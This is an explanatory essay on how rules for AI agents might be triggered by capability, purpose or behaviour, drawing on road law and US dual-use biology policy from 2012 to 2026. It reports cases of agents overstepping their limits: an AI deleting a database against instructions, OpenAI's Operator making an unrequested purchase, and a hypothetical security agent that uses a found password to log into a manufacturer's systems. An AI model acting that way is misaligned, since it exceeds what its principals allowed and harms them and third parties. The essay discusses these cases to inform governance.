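# Should oversight of AI agents classify them by capability, intended use or observed behaviour?

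## Three things a rule can look at

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human supervision. This includes a system that orders stock, sets prices and bargains with customers for a month, but not a chatbot that answers a question and stops. People who write rules for agents have to decide which ones to cover and which need stricter treatment. They can base those decisions on three kinds of fact: what an agent could do, what people mean it to do, and what it has done.

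*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real shopkeeping system. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude worked out which drinks employees wanted and found suppliers. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version, running a machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The money hardly mattered, but a regulator would get a different picture of the case from each kind of fact. In capability, the model could handle suppliers and money. Its intended use was harmless, and its observed behaviour was erratic.

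The word "agent" is too broad to classify systems for oversight. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction or control, in every one. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, is broad enough to include a thermostat. They add three more properties: efficacy (roughly, how far a system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. They treat all four as matters of degree. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) has a longer list of attributes, drawn from 21 scholarly works, that includes the ability to coordinate with other agents. A rule for "AI agents" would therefore cover very different systems, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that a single standard would put needless barriers in front of some and leave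 dangerous gaps around others.

### Triggers in ordinary law

A trigger is the fact that brings a case under a rule or moves it to a stricter tier. British road and drug law has clear examples of triggers based on capability, intended use and observed behaviour.

A capability trigger depends on what a thing could do, whether or not anyone intends to do it. Motorcycle licences work this way. According to the government's guide *Driving licence categories*, a category A1 licence covers motorbikes with engines up to 125cc and 11 kilowatts of power, category A2 goes up to 35 kilowatts, and anything more powerful needs category A. *Motorcycle and moped tests* lists the minimum ages for the three categories as 17, 19 and 24 (or 21 for riders who work their way up). A cautious 20-year-old who would never ride above 40 miles an hour still cannot get a category A licence. Category A2 also excludes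 any motorbike derived from one with more than double its power, presumably because an owner could restore the power that had been removed.

An intended-use trigger depends on purpose. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Drug Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists possession of a controlled drug and possession with intent to supply as separate offences. The drugs may be identical in both. Police can't observe purpose directly, so the court has to infer it. Criminal Defence Barrister's *Possession With Intent to Supply Drugs*, a guide for lay readers, describes cases that depend on circumstantial evidence and on whether the quantity or surroundings are enough to show a plan to supply.

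An observed-behaviour trigger depends on what somebody or something has done, in use or in a test. British courts can put penalty points on the record of a driver convicted of a motoring offence, and according to *Penalty points (endorsements)*, a driver who gets 12 or more within three years can lose their licence. *Driving disqualifications* lists possible bans of six months the first time and a year the second. *Penalty points (endorsements)* gives a lower limit for new drivers, who must retake both parts of the driving test if they reach six points within two years of passing it. Road law uses this trigger alongside one based on engine power, which determines what a newcomer may ride.

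### Judging a trigger

A trigger is of little use unless somebody learns the fact in time. Anyone can read an engine's power off the specification before the motorbike leaves the showroom. Intent to supply also exists before the supply, though the police may discover it only when they search someone. Penalty points come after the bad driving, and sometimes after a crash. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, describes the trade-off between preventing harm and responding to it. Prevention is most valuable when nobody can reverse the harm, but lawmakers then have to predict the harm and may make the rule too broad. Responding afterwards lets them learn from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. Tests partly solve this problem, because an examiner sees how a learner drives before the learner is allowed to drive alone.

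It also matters who holds the evidence. Police officers and cameras can catch drivers misbehaving on public roads, but software runs on private servers. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that platforms suspected of causing psychological harm through chatbots and social media often have sole control of the behavioural data. A regulator who wanted to act on an agent's conduct would face the same difficulty with the agent's logs.

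Purpose is the easiest of the three facts to fake, because it takes only one false sentence. Faking low capability takes some engineering, as with the throttled motorbike. A clean record takes good conduct, good concealment, or some of both, as with the driver who slows down only for the camera.

Every trigger gets some cases wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article on how rules for new technology fail, borrows two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is overinclusive when it covers harmless cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones. The article applies both terms to H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. A ban meant to spare visitors diesel fumes also excludes vehicles that emit none, and one meant to stop loud music misses any loudspeaker that isn't inside a vehicle. Similarly, the motorcycle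 categories restrict a placid twenty-year-old but allow a reckless rider on a small machine. A rule based on intent misses people who lie convincingly about their intent and people who do harm without meaning to. Penalty points apply only after a first offence has happened.

Lawmakers often accept such errors to get a rule that people can follow. Schauer's example is the speed limit. Some driving above 55 miles an hour is safe and some driving below it is not, but "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to obey and to enforce than "drive safely".

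### Proxies and how they drift

The speed limit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about. A proxy can fit well when it becomes law and badly ten years later. British driving licences provide a small example. An ordinary car licence covers vehicles up to 3,500 kilograms, or 4,250 if they run on electricity or hydrogen, and the weight limit for light quad bikes excludes the batteries. Weight was presumably a fair guide to the kind of vehicle until manufacturers began to install heavy batteries, and officials then had to adjust the limits.

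*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a much worse case, the US export controls on supercomputers, which were meant to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons designers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000 alone, ending at 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap, uncontrolled computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The government kept this kind of control until 2006.

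Sometimes a new product does the same thing as a regulated one, but in a way the rule's drafters never considered. In 1992 Congress wrote elaborate royalty rules for digital audio recorders, expecting digital tape to take over, and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the definition. An early MP3 player, the Rio, copied its music from hard drives. A federal appeals court held that the law did not cover it, and the law soon had little effect. Companies can also deliberately design products to fall outside a rule. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and went on selling them there until the Commerce Department revised the restrictions a year later.

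Other proxies are poor from the start. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales, dropped a plan to grade drug possession by quantity after respondents called quantity an arbitrary measure. Some users buy in bulk to limit their contact with criminals, and dependent users need more, so the amount someone carries is a weak guide to how much blame they deserve.

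For AI models, a common proxy is the amount of computation used in training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that this proxy will become less accurate in two ways. More projects will cross any fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper, and models below the threshold will become more capable as algorithms improve.

### Whose purpose?

Intended use is complicated because more than one party has intentions for an AI system. The provider builds or supplies the system, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it instructions. The purpose the provider declares may be unrelated to what the user wants from the system.

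Nitrous oxide shows how awkward this gets. It has lawful uses in healthcare, catering and the motor trade, but some people inhale it as a drug. Parliament made it a controlled substance in November 2023, with exemptions for legitimate uses. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that the exemptions do not protect anyone who intends to inhale the gas wrongfully, knows that somebody else is likely to, or is reckless about whether they will. A seller therefore cannot rely on a "for catering use" label and ignore what the buyer is likely to do with the gas.

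Declared purpose is convenient for regulators because they can read it before the provider sells anything. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, assigns systems to risk tiers largely by their intended use. But the provider writes the declaration and has a reason to write it narrowly. The user's purpose is more directly related to any harm, though it is much harder to learn.

### What agents change

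An agent's affordances are the tools, permissions and connections that people give it, and they determine what it can affect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which counts permissions separately, uses email as an example. A model may be capable of corresponding with strangers, but it cannot do so until somebody connects it to a mail system. Similarly, an agent may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there. Adding the connection or the permission does not change the model itself. Affordances can also change over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that operators may widen a system's role during deployment, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence about later ones.

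The word "capability" is ambiguous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses it to mean what a system can do under ideal conditions, with skilled prompting and ample resources. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses it to mean the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools it has. An inspector could test the first kind of capability once per model, but would have to retest the second whenever an operator added a tool, because new tools and access can change what the system can do.

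Purpose is also harder to apply to agents, because an agent can do something that no person intended. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives two examples. One AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before making purchases. In the Operator case, the provider's and the user's purposes were both innocent, and both ruled out what happened. A statement of purpose does not reveal a system's propensity, which is what it tends to do under real conditions. The *Playbook* classes both incidents as minor deviations that are easy to contain, so they are evidence that unintended action occurs but don't show how bad it could get.

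### An agent that finds and repairs software flaws

Software security brings most of these difficulties together. Companies already sell agents that find and repair flaws. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one agent that finds flaws, another that picks out those an attacker could exploit, and another that drafts and checks a repair for a developer to approve. Hospitals particularly need such tools. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, has announced up to $43 million for ten teams, aiming to secure vulnerable hospital equipment in days instead of months (*UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*). Google has said that its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw in hospital software used around the world (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Kovacs (2026),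 in *Amazon*, reports that company's finding that China-linked hackers have also used autonomous agents, in their case to discover and exploit an unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program.

A hypothetical agent of this kind runs on one model and comes from one provider. It searches a program for flaws, writes a short attack to prove that each flaw is real, then writes and tests a repair.

A hospital's security team runs the agent on copies of the software from the hospital's infusion pumps and scanners, on a network that isn't connected to the wards. The agent cannot install anything, and a team member must approve each repair first.

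An extortionist subscribes to the same agent. He tells it he is a contractor testing a hospital's defences, connects it to the internet and gives it the hospital's network address. He keeps the attacks it writes and throws away the repairs. Then he locks the hospital's patient records and demands money.

On another day, the hospital's team asks the agent to fix one flaw in the server that stores its scans, and connects it to the manufacturer's website to download updates. While working, the agent finds a password for the manufacturer's internal systems. It logs in and starts checking whether other hospitals' servers have the same flaw. Neither the team nor the provider intended this. The team finds out two days later, when the manufacturer calls.

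## US policy on dual-use biology from 2012 to 2025: a list of pathogens and a list of experiments

Between 2012 and 2025 the US government tried to identify dangerous biological research with two lists, one of pathogens and one of types of experiment. Research is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm, as most biology is to some degree. The lists separated a small part of it, called dual use research of concern (DURC), from the rest. They worked mainly as a capability trigger, since officials assumed that the scientists meant well and asked what somebody else could do with the results.

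### From the Fink Report to the bird flu papers

The approach goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council study known as the Fink Report. It recommended review of seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or let it infect new species. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the government set up an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in 2005 on the report's advice. In 2007 the board proposed the narrower category of "dual use research of concern" (DURC) to stress that only a few experiments should raise serious concern.

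The US government adopted a government-wide review policy only after a scare over bird flu. In 2011 two teams with US funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the H5N1 virus could pass between mammals through the air. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it killed roughly 60% of those known to have caught it. Late that year the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers and officials had given a classified briefing, the board voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. CIDRAP News' *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012) reports that, according to the acting chair, the votes differed because Kawaoka had used a hybrid virus, which the board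 thought less risky.

The board had little power. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for both studies, told the board's members that they had no authority to redact a manuscript. By then the scientists had also finished the experiments and written them up, so only publication could still be controlled. The policy the government announced that same week put the first check much earlier, when a scientist applies for funding.

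### The 2012 procedure

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* told federal agencies to check the life-science research that they funded or conducted. Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation to NIH advisers, drew the process as a series of filters:

1. Does the project involve any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins? If not, the review stops.
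2. Does it produce, aim to produce, or seem reasonably likely to produce any of seven listed effects? If not, the review stops.
3. Does it meet the definition of DURC? If not, the review stops.
4. If it does, the agency weighs the risks and benefits and draws up a risk-mitigation plan with the researchers.

The 15 names include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, both smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest are listed because they threaten livestock. (Biologists call all of these "agents", a term unrelated to AI agents.) Federal law already controlled who could hold these 15 and how laboratories secured them. The new policy added oversight of the knowledge gained from working with them.

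The seven effects are close relatives of the Fink Report's seven experiments:

- making the pathogen or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine "without clinical or agricultural justification"
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
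- recreating an extinct pathogen or toxin, provided that it is one of the 15

The words about justification make purpose part of the test for that effect, since a vaccine developer may have a good reason to study how a virus escapes immunity. The other six effects count regardless of the reason for the work.

The effects check combines all three kinds of trigger. A project is in scope if it "produces" an effect (observation), if the researchers aim to produce the effect (purpose), or if reviewers can reasonably anticipate it (a forecast of what the experiment could do). A scientist therefore can't avoid review by saying that the dangerous result is only a possible by-product.

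The definition of DURC also requires a forecast, in this case of what other people could do with the research. The U.S. government defined DURC as life-science research that reviewers can reasonably expect, based on current understanding, to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply. The misuse must pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences, to public health and safety, agriculture, the environment, materiel (supplies and equipment) or national security. Reviewers do not need to identify anyone who wants to misuse the work.

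As Fauci (2012), then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told the Senate, the label did not necessarily mean that scientists should avoid the research or withhold the results. A mitigation plan could change the experiment's design, add security measures, require tests of whether existing drugs worked against the altered pathogen, or set how and where the scientists would publish. If those measures weren't enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research or refuse to fund it.

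### "Reasonably anticipated", and who decides

The 2012 policy uses the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in both its effects check and its definition of DURC but doesn't define it. Its successor, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), does. An outcome counts if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it to occur with "a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The definition gives no number, so two experts who both put the chance at 5% could disagree about whether that is trivial.

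Scientists are also better prepared to predict an experiment's biological results than their misuse. A virologist has some basis for predicting whether a mutation will change a virus's host range, but Patterson noted that traditional life-science training doesn't cover how to judge whether a stranger could turn the finding into a weapon. She described the DURC decision as more of a "judgment call" than the reviews that universities already ran for animal experiments, human subjects and recombinant DNA.

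At first the funding agency made that decision. In September 2014 the government released a second policy, which took effect a year later and gave much of the work to universities and other research institutions. Under this policy, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the principal investigator, the scientist in charge, identifies work with any of the 15 pathogens and toxins and first assesses it for the seven effects. A committee of at least five people at the institution then decides whether the project is DURC. The institution has 30 days to notify the government of its decision and 90 days to send the funder a draft mitigation plan, and the funder has 60 days to approve a final version.

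Under the draft policy, investigators only had to report which pathogens they used. Nine of the 14 comments on this point supported having them assess the effects as well. Four opposed it, because the assessment was subjective and investigators might lack the expertise. Asking scientists whether their own projects need extra scrutiny also creates a conflict of interest. The committee could guard against this only in projects with a listed pathogen.

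The 2014 policy also required an investigator to tell the committee as soon as work with a listed pathogen produced one of the seven effects, even if nobody had expected it. The policy otherwise relied on forecasts, but this requirement was triggered by observed behaviour.

An AI rule with the same design would put the hospital's security team and the extortionist from the software-repair example in the same class, because somebody could misuse the agent's attacks in either case. Both would need a mitigation plan, whatever their stated purpose. If no reviewer had anticipated the agent's unplanned login to the manufacturer's systems, only the duty to report new results would cover it, and that duty depends on somebody noticing the login.

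### How many projects the filters caught

The filters flagged few projects. According to CIDRAP News, Fauci gave the Senate NIH's figures in April 2012, a month after the policy appeared. In its inventory, NIH found no DURC concerns in 404 projects at its own laboratories and found them in 10 of the 381 projects (2.6%) that it funded elsewhere. Seven of the ten involved influenza. NIH funds far more than these 785 projects, so they had presumably already been selected by some first screen. A Department of Homeland Security official said that between 5 and 10 of his department's 225 projects fell into its highest tier of concern.

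These are early counts from agencies that were judging their own portfolios. The policy required agencies to send further reports twice a year to the President's homeland security adviser, but not to the public. In June 2017 a White House official told the National Academies that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction in a mitigation plan under the 2012 policy. The argument over H5N1 had been about restricting publication, but five years later agencies had apparently never needed or never wanted to use that power.

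A low count could mean that dangerous research is rare, or that the filters missed some of it. Nobody can tell which from the count alone, because agencies did not count the projects that the first filter excluded.

### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, with Seth Lederman, the chief executive of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, published an account of making the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and scientists believed it was extinct in nature. Infectious Disease News (2018) reports that Tonix, which funded the study and helped formulate it, wanted a smallpox vaccine with fewer side effects. Evans also hoped to learn how to build more complex viruses for treating cancer.

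Critics argued that the team had in effect revealed the recipe for making smallpox in any laboratory, according to Michigan Public (2018). Evans replied that scientists had known for years that such a synthesis was possible and that none of his colleagues were surprised. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, said in ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats* that horsepox isn't dangerous to humans. He considered the risks more distant than those of an H5N1 virus that spreads between mammals, but said the techniques apply directly to smallpox.

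Under the 2012 procedure, the review would end at the first check because horsepox is not among the 15 listed agents. The seventh effect covers bringing back extinct viruses, but only those on the list, which includes both smallpox viruses. A team could therefore develop a method for making a listed virus by working on an unlisted relative, and no reviewer would have to consider the connection.

The work was even further out of the policy's reach because it was done in Canada with money from a US company. *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) also acknowledges long-term support from Canadian public funders. Under the National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), if a US institution takes any federal money for life-science research, all its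 work with the 15 pathogens and toxins is in scope, whoever pays. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore slightly overstated the limits when it wrote that US dual-use rules don't apply to privately funded research or to research abroad. But NTI was right that the list was the more basic obstacle, since the policy probably would not have applied even if the work had been federally funded and done in an American laboratory.

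NTI found no clear or routine process for considering the dual-use risks before publication, although the investigators had pointed them out. ContagionLive's *Mail Ordering Your Way to Horsepox* concludes that the research went ahead without the necessary review. Pandora Report's *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2018) finds that if the work had been done in the US, the biosecurity policies, followed to the letter, would not have applied, but biosafety and ethics policies probably would have. A university's biosafety committee would have examined the risk of accidental infection, but would have considered deliberate misuse only if the university had chosen to go beyond federal policy.

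### Wider scope in 2017 and 2024

In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that it believed the pause covered. In 2017 the White House published guidance for ending the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services turned it into a review framework known as P3CO. The framework covered proposals based on what the pathogen could do rather than a list of names, and applied when reviewers expected a project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic.

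Officials found this harder to apply than a list of names, since people can at least agree on whether a virus is on a list. In one disputed NIH-funded study, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1, and the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics said that both the pause and the 2017 framework should have covered the work. Others said that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly decided that neither policy applied.

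The framework also reached very few projects. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, lists four. Reviewers accepted two in 2018 with changes to the terms. They rejected the pandemic-pathogen parts of two others, which NIH had referred in 2019 and 2024. Four projects are too few to tell us much about how strict the reviewers were, but the rejections show that they were willing to refuse.

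In May 2024 the government merged these policies into one, with two categories. Category 1 kept the three filters of 2012 but widened each. It replaced the 15 named agents with every pathogen and toxin on the federal select-agent lists, everything in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most of the second-highest group, with exceptions such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. It expanded the list of effects from seven to nine. The old definition of DURC covered results that somebody could misapply directly, and the new one also covered results that somebody could misapply with "no, or only minor, modification".

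Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework. It covered work on a pathogen that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, or work that might turn another pathogen into such a pathogen. The work also had to be likely to make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, or had to involve recreating or handling an extinct or already enhanced pandemic pathogen. Category 1 projects needed review by the institution and the funding agency, and Category 2 projects could also need approval from the agency's parent department.

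The 2024 policy also provided for pathogens too new to be on any list. If nobody had assigned a pathogen to a risk group or a safety level, the institution had to assess it, and it was in scope if it needed one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment. Horsepox would probably still have been out of scope. It was not a select agent, it isn't dangerous to people, and it was not among the policy's examples of extinct pathogens, which were the smallpox viruses and 1918 influenza. The policy encouraged scientists to stay vigilant about research outside its scope but did not require them to do anything about it.

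Whether the new rules applied also still depended on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a consultancy's estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, say that the order rescinded the policy, while ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* says that agencies will revise or replace it. The replacement, which came in July 2026, is based on outcomes instead of lists.

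### The argument over lists

A list makes clear what the rules cover. A laboratory manager can compare 15 names with the labels in the freezer in a few minutes, and a manager at another university with the same samples will get the same answer. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the new policy. Participants complained that its vague terms would lead institutions to interpret the rules differently, and one asked how anybody was supposed to define "reasonably".

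Lists also save effort, because they exclude most projects from review before anyone has to think hard about them. One participant said that scientists at their university change the host range of ordinary laboratory organisms "all the time", and dreaded reviewing every *E. coli* on campus. Read strictly, the 2024 policy would have spared most of that work, because Category 1 applied only to the more dangerous pathogens. The complaint is a better argument against a rule with no list of pathogens. In 2013, a public commenter on the draft policy proposed such a rule, under which the government would drop the 15 names and review any research with one of the seven effects. If the drafters had also removed the cross-reference to the list, that rule would have covered horsepox, along with a great deal of routine microbiology.

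It is uncertain how much a wider scope would burden research. Of the 18 comments the government received in 2013 on expanding the scope, eight predicted harm to research. But one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and high-containment work for dual-use risks said the wider scope was no extra burden. In 2023, some 150 virologists warned that cumbersome rules would leave humanity more exposed to future outbreaks (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). These are mostly predictions from people who know the work but have a stake in the answer because they would have to comply with the rules.

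The main objection to lists is that new dangers tend to come from things that aren't on them. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argues that the government spends heavily on research it already knows to be worrying and has barely anything left for the rest, so surprises are most likely where nobody is looking. A participant at the 2024 workshop warned that people start to treat whatever is off the list as "automatically okay". A list of dangerous AI capabilities could lead developers to treat unlisted capabilities the same way.

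Officials can update a list, but they were slow to update this one. In 2014 the government explained that it had kept the list to 15 entries because DURC review was new to many institutions, and it promised to reconsider once they had some experience. The wider list came ten years later. A better argument for a list is that it can set a minimum. The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) describes a workshop where one participant said that some American institutions were using the list as a starting point and screening a wider range of research. Scientists could also voluntarily bring doubtful projects to the new committees. But participants also heard that scientists at institutions with no listed pathogens might have no committee to consult.

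Some harmful knowledge involves no pathogen. In 2022 researchers at a US drug company described how they had used an AI model for predicting toxicity to search for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones. In under six hours it generated 40,000 that were likely to be lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola, but misuse had never occurred to them. Gillum (2025) criticises US biosecurity rules and bills for concentrating on samples and laboratory access when scientists can store DNA as data and run some experiments on a laptop. In 2013 the government asked whether the DURC policy should cover computer modelling of the 15 pathogens and toxins, and then left modelling out. Including it would not have covered the drug company's work, because the company was designing chemicals, which no list of pathogens would include. A rule tied to federal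 grants might not apply to the company anyway.

Critics also say that lists encourage box-ticking. Participants at the 2018 workshop feared that dual-use review would become a "box-checking exercise" that senior scientists would hand to their assistants, but they were talking about funders who ask applicants to assess the dual-use potential of their proposals. Applicants can do that assessment carelessly with or without a list of pathogens. Without a list, many more applicants would have to do it, and most of them would have nothing dangerous to report.

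## The 2026 US biology policy: outcomes in place of lists

The US government dropped its list of pathogens in two steps. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which defined dangerous research by its outcomes. In July 2026 the White House turned that definition into a full policy. The policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous work and sets up a review for work that comes close to it.

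### The 2025 order and the 40 suspended projects

The order is about "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as infecting a new species, often so that scientists can study how it might evolve. Under the order, such research is dangerous if it could have significant societal consequences and would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. These outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy.

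Agencies had to suspend federally funded work of this kind at least until the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote a permanent policy, which was due within 120 days, by September 2, 2025. OSTP also had 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It missed both deadlines (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). The permanent policy came more than ten months late, so a definition meant to last four months stayed in use for over a year.

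According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH announced two days after the order that it would accept no new applications for such research. NIH issued a second notice in June, and the University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would now suspend existing projects too. NIH suspended 40 projects in July.

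Even opponents of gain-of-function research disliked the selection. Britschgi reports that it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public and arguably didn't meet the definition, but almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long campaigned against this research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and carried on. He accused NIH's virology staff of deliberately failing to report them. His claim about their motive is a guess, and staff could have reached the same result by honestly reading a vague definition narrowly. If the critics are right, the definition covered too much work on bacteria and too little on viruses. The old list left less room for such errors, because bird flu was one of its 15 entries.

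### Intention, result and risk in one test

OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, and the administration released it on July 28. It bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative societal consequences.

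The word "seeks" makes purpose a trigger, so a project that set out to make an H5N1 virus that spreads between mammals would count even if it was likely to fail.

"Achieves" is a trigger based on observation. Suppose a team tries to weaken a virus for a vaccine and finds that the altered virus spreads more easily. The work meets this part of the test from then on, although nobody wanted or expected the result.

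"Has a substantial risk of achieving" works as a capability trigger because it depends on what the experiment could produce. In a case like the bat virus WIV1, reviewers would now ask before the experiment whether it had a substantial chance of changing which hosts the virus could infect, and a purely scientific aim would not exempt it. The executive order used only the words "seek or achieve", so on a literal reading, scientists could run an experiment that was likely to produce a dangerous virus, as long as they weren't trying to make one and hadn't made one yet.

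Any one of the three, including a bad purpose, is enough to bring a project under the ban, and a good purpose doesn't exempt it. The 2026 version also drops the 2012 exception for work on immunity and vaccines that had a "clinical or agricultural justification". Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. But the policy does not explain how this fits with a flat ban.

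The policy also starts from a much wider range of agents than a list of 15. A "biological agent" can be any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin capable of harming a living thing, spoiling food or water, or damaging equipment. The seventh outcome, recreating an extinct agent, no longer depends on a list, so it would cover horsepox. Another footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones.

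### Significant negative societal consequences

Without the list, the condition about consequences is the main limit on what the ban covers. Scientists who change the host range of a common laboratory bacterium produce one of the seven outcomes, but the ban covers their work only if it could seriously damage society.

The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as a substantially negative effect on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. A crop disease could therefore qualify without making anyone ill. Smaller effects on several sectors can add up to a significant one. The harm can also be an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that someone could use to cause harm.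 Reviewers of a horsepox proposal would have to consider whether the method could help somebody make smallpox, which the 2012 procedure did not require.

All this helps define which kinds of harm count, but not how severe or how likely the harm must be. "Substantially negative" is no more precise than "significant", and "could result in" sets no minimum probability.

Research below the level of the ban may still need review. The policy calls it "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and have the same kind of consequences. The U.S. Government defines "has the potential" by "a non-trivial likelihood", the same phrase it used to define "reasonably anticipated" in 2024, but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Two virologists who put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 5% still have to agree on whether that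 is trivial, which would exempt the project from special review, and whether it is substantial, which would rule out government funding.

### How a proposal gets through

A virologist might want to grow a strain of bird flu in cattle cells to see how the infection damages them. She isn't trying to change the virus, but it might adapt to the cells.

Before applying for federal life-science funding, every researcher must decide whether her project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to her answer in writing, even if she has never worked with a dangerous pathogen. If she answers no, her university must confirm that she evaluated the project correctly, and the funder checks it again.

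If she thinks the project may qualify, it goes to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee must complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application is submitted. If the funder is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan.

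Plans under the earlier policies allowed researchers to do worrying work more safely, whereas the new plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist might, for instance, propose using a weakened strain. The U.S. Government adds that this is not a plan for carrying out dangerous or potentially dangerous research, which is confusing because the plan accompanies potentially dangerous research.

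The funder then sends the papers to a new independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel checks that the project does not meet the definition of banned research. It should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in an expedited review for a declared emergency or for work critical to national security. The funder makes the final decision.

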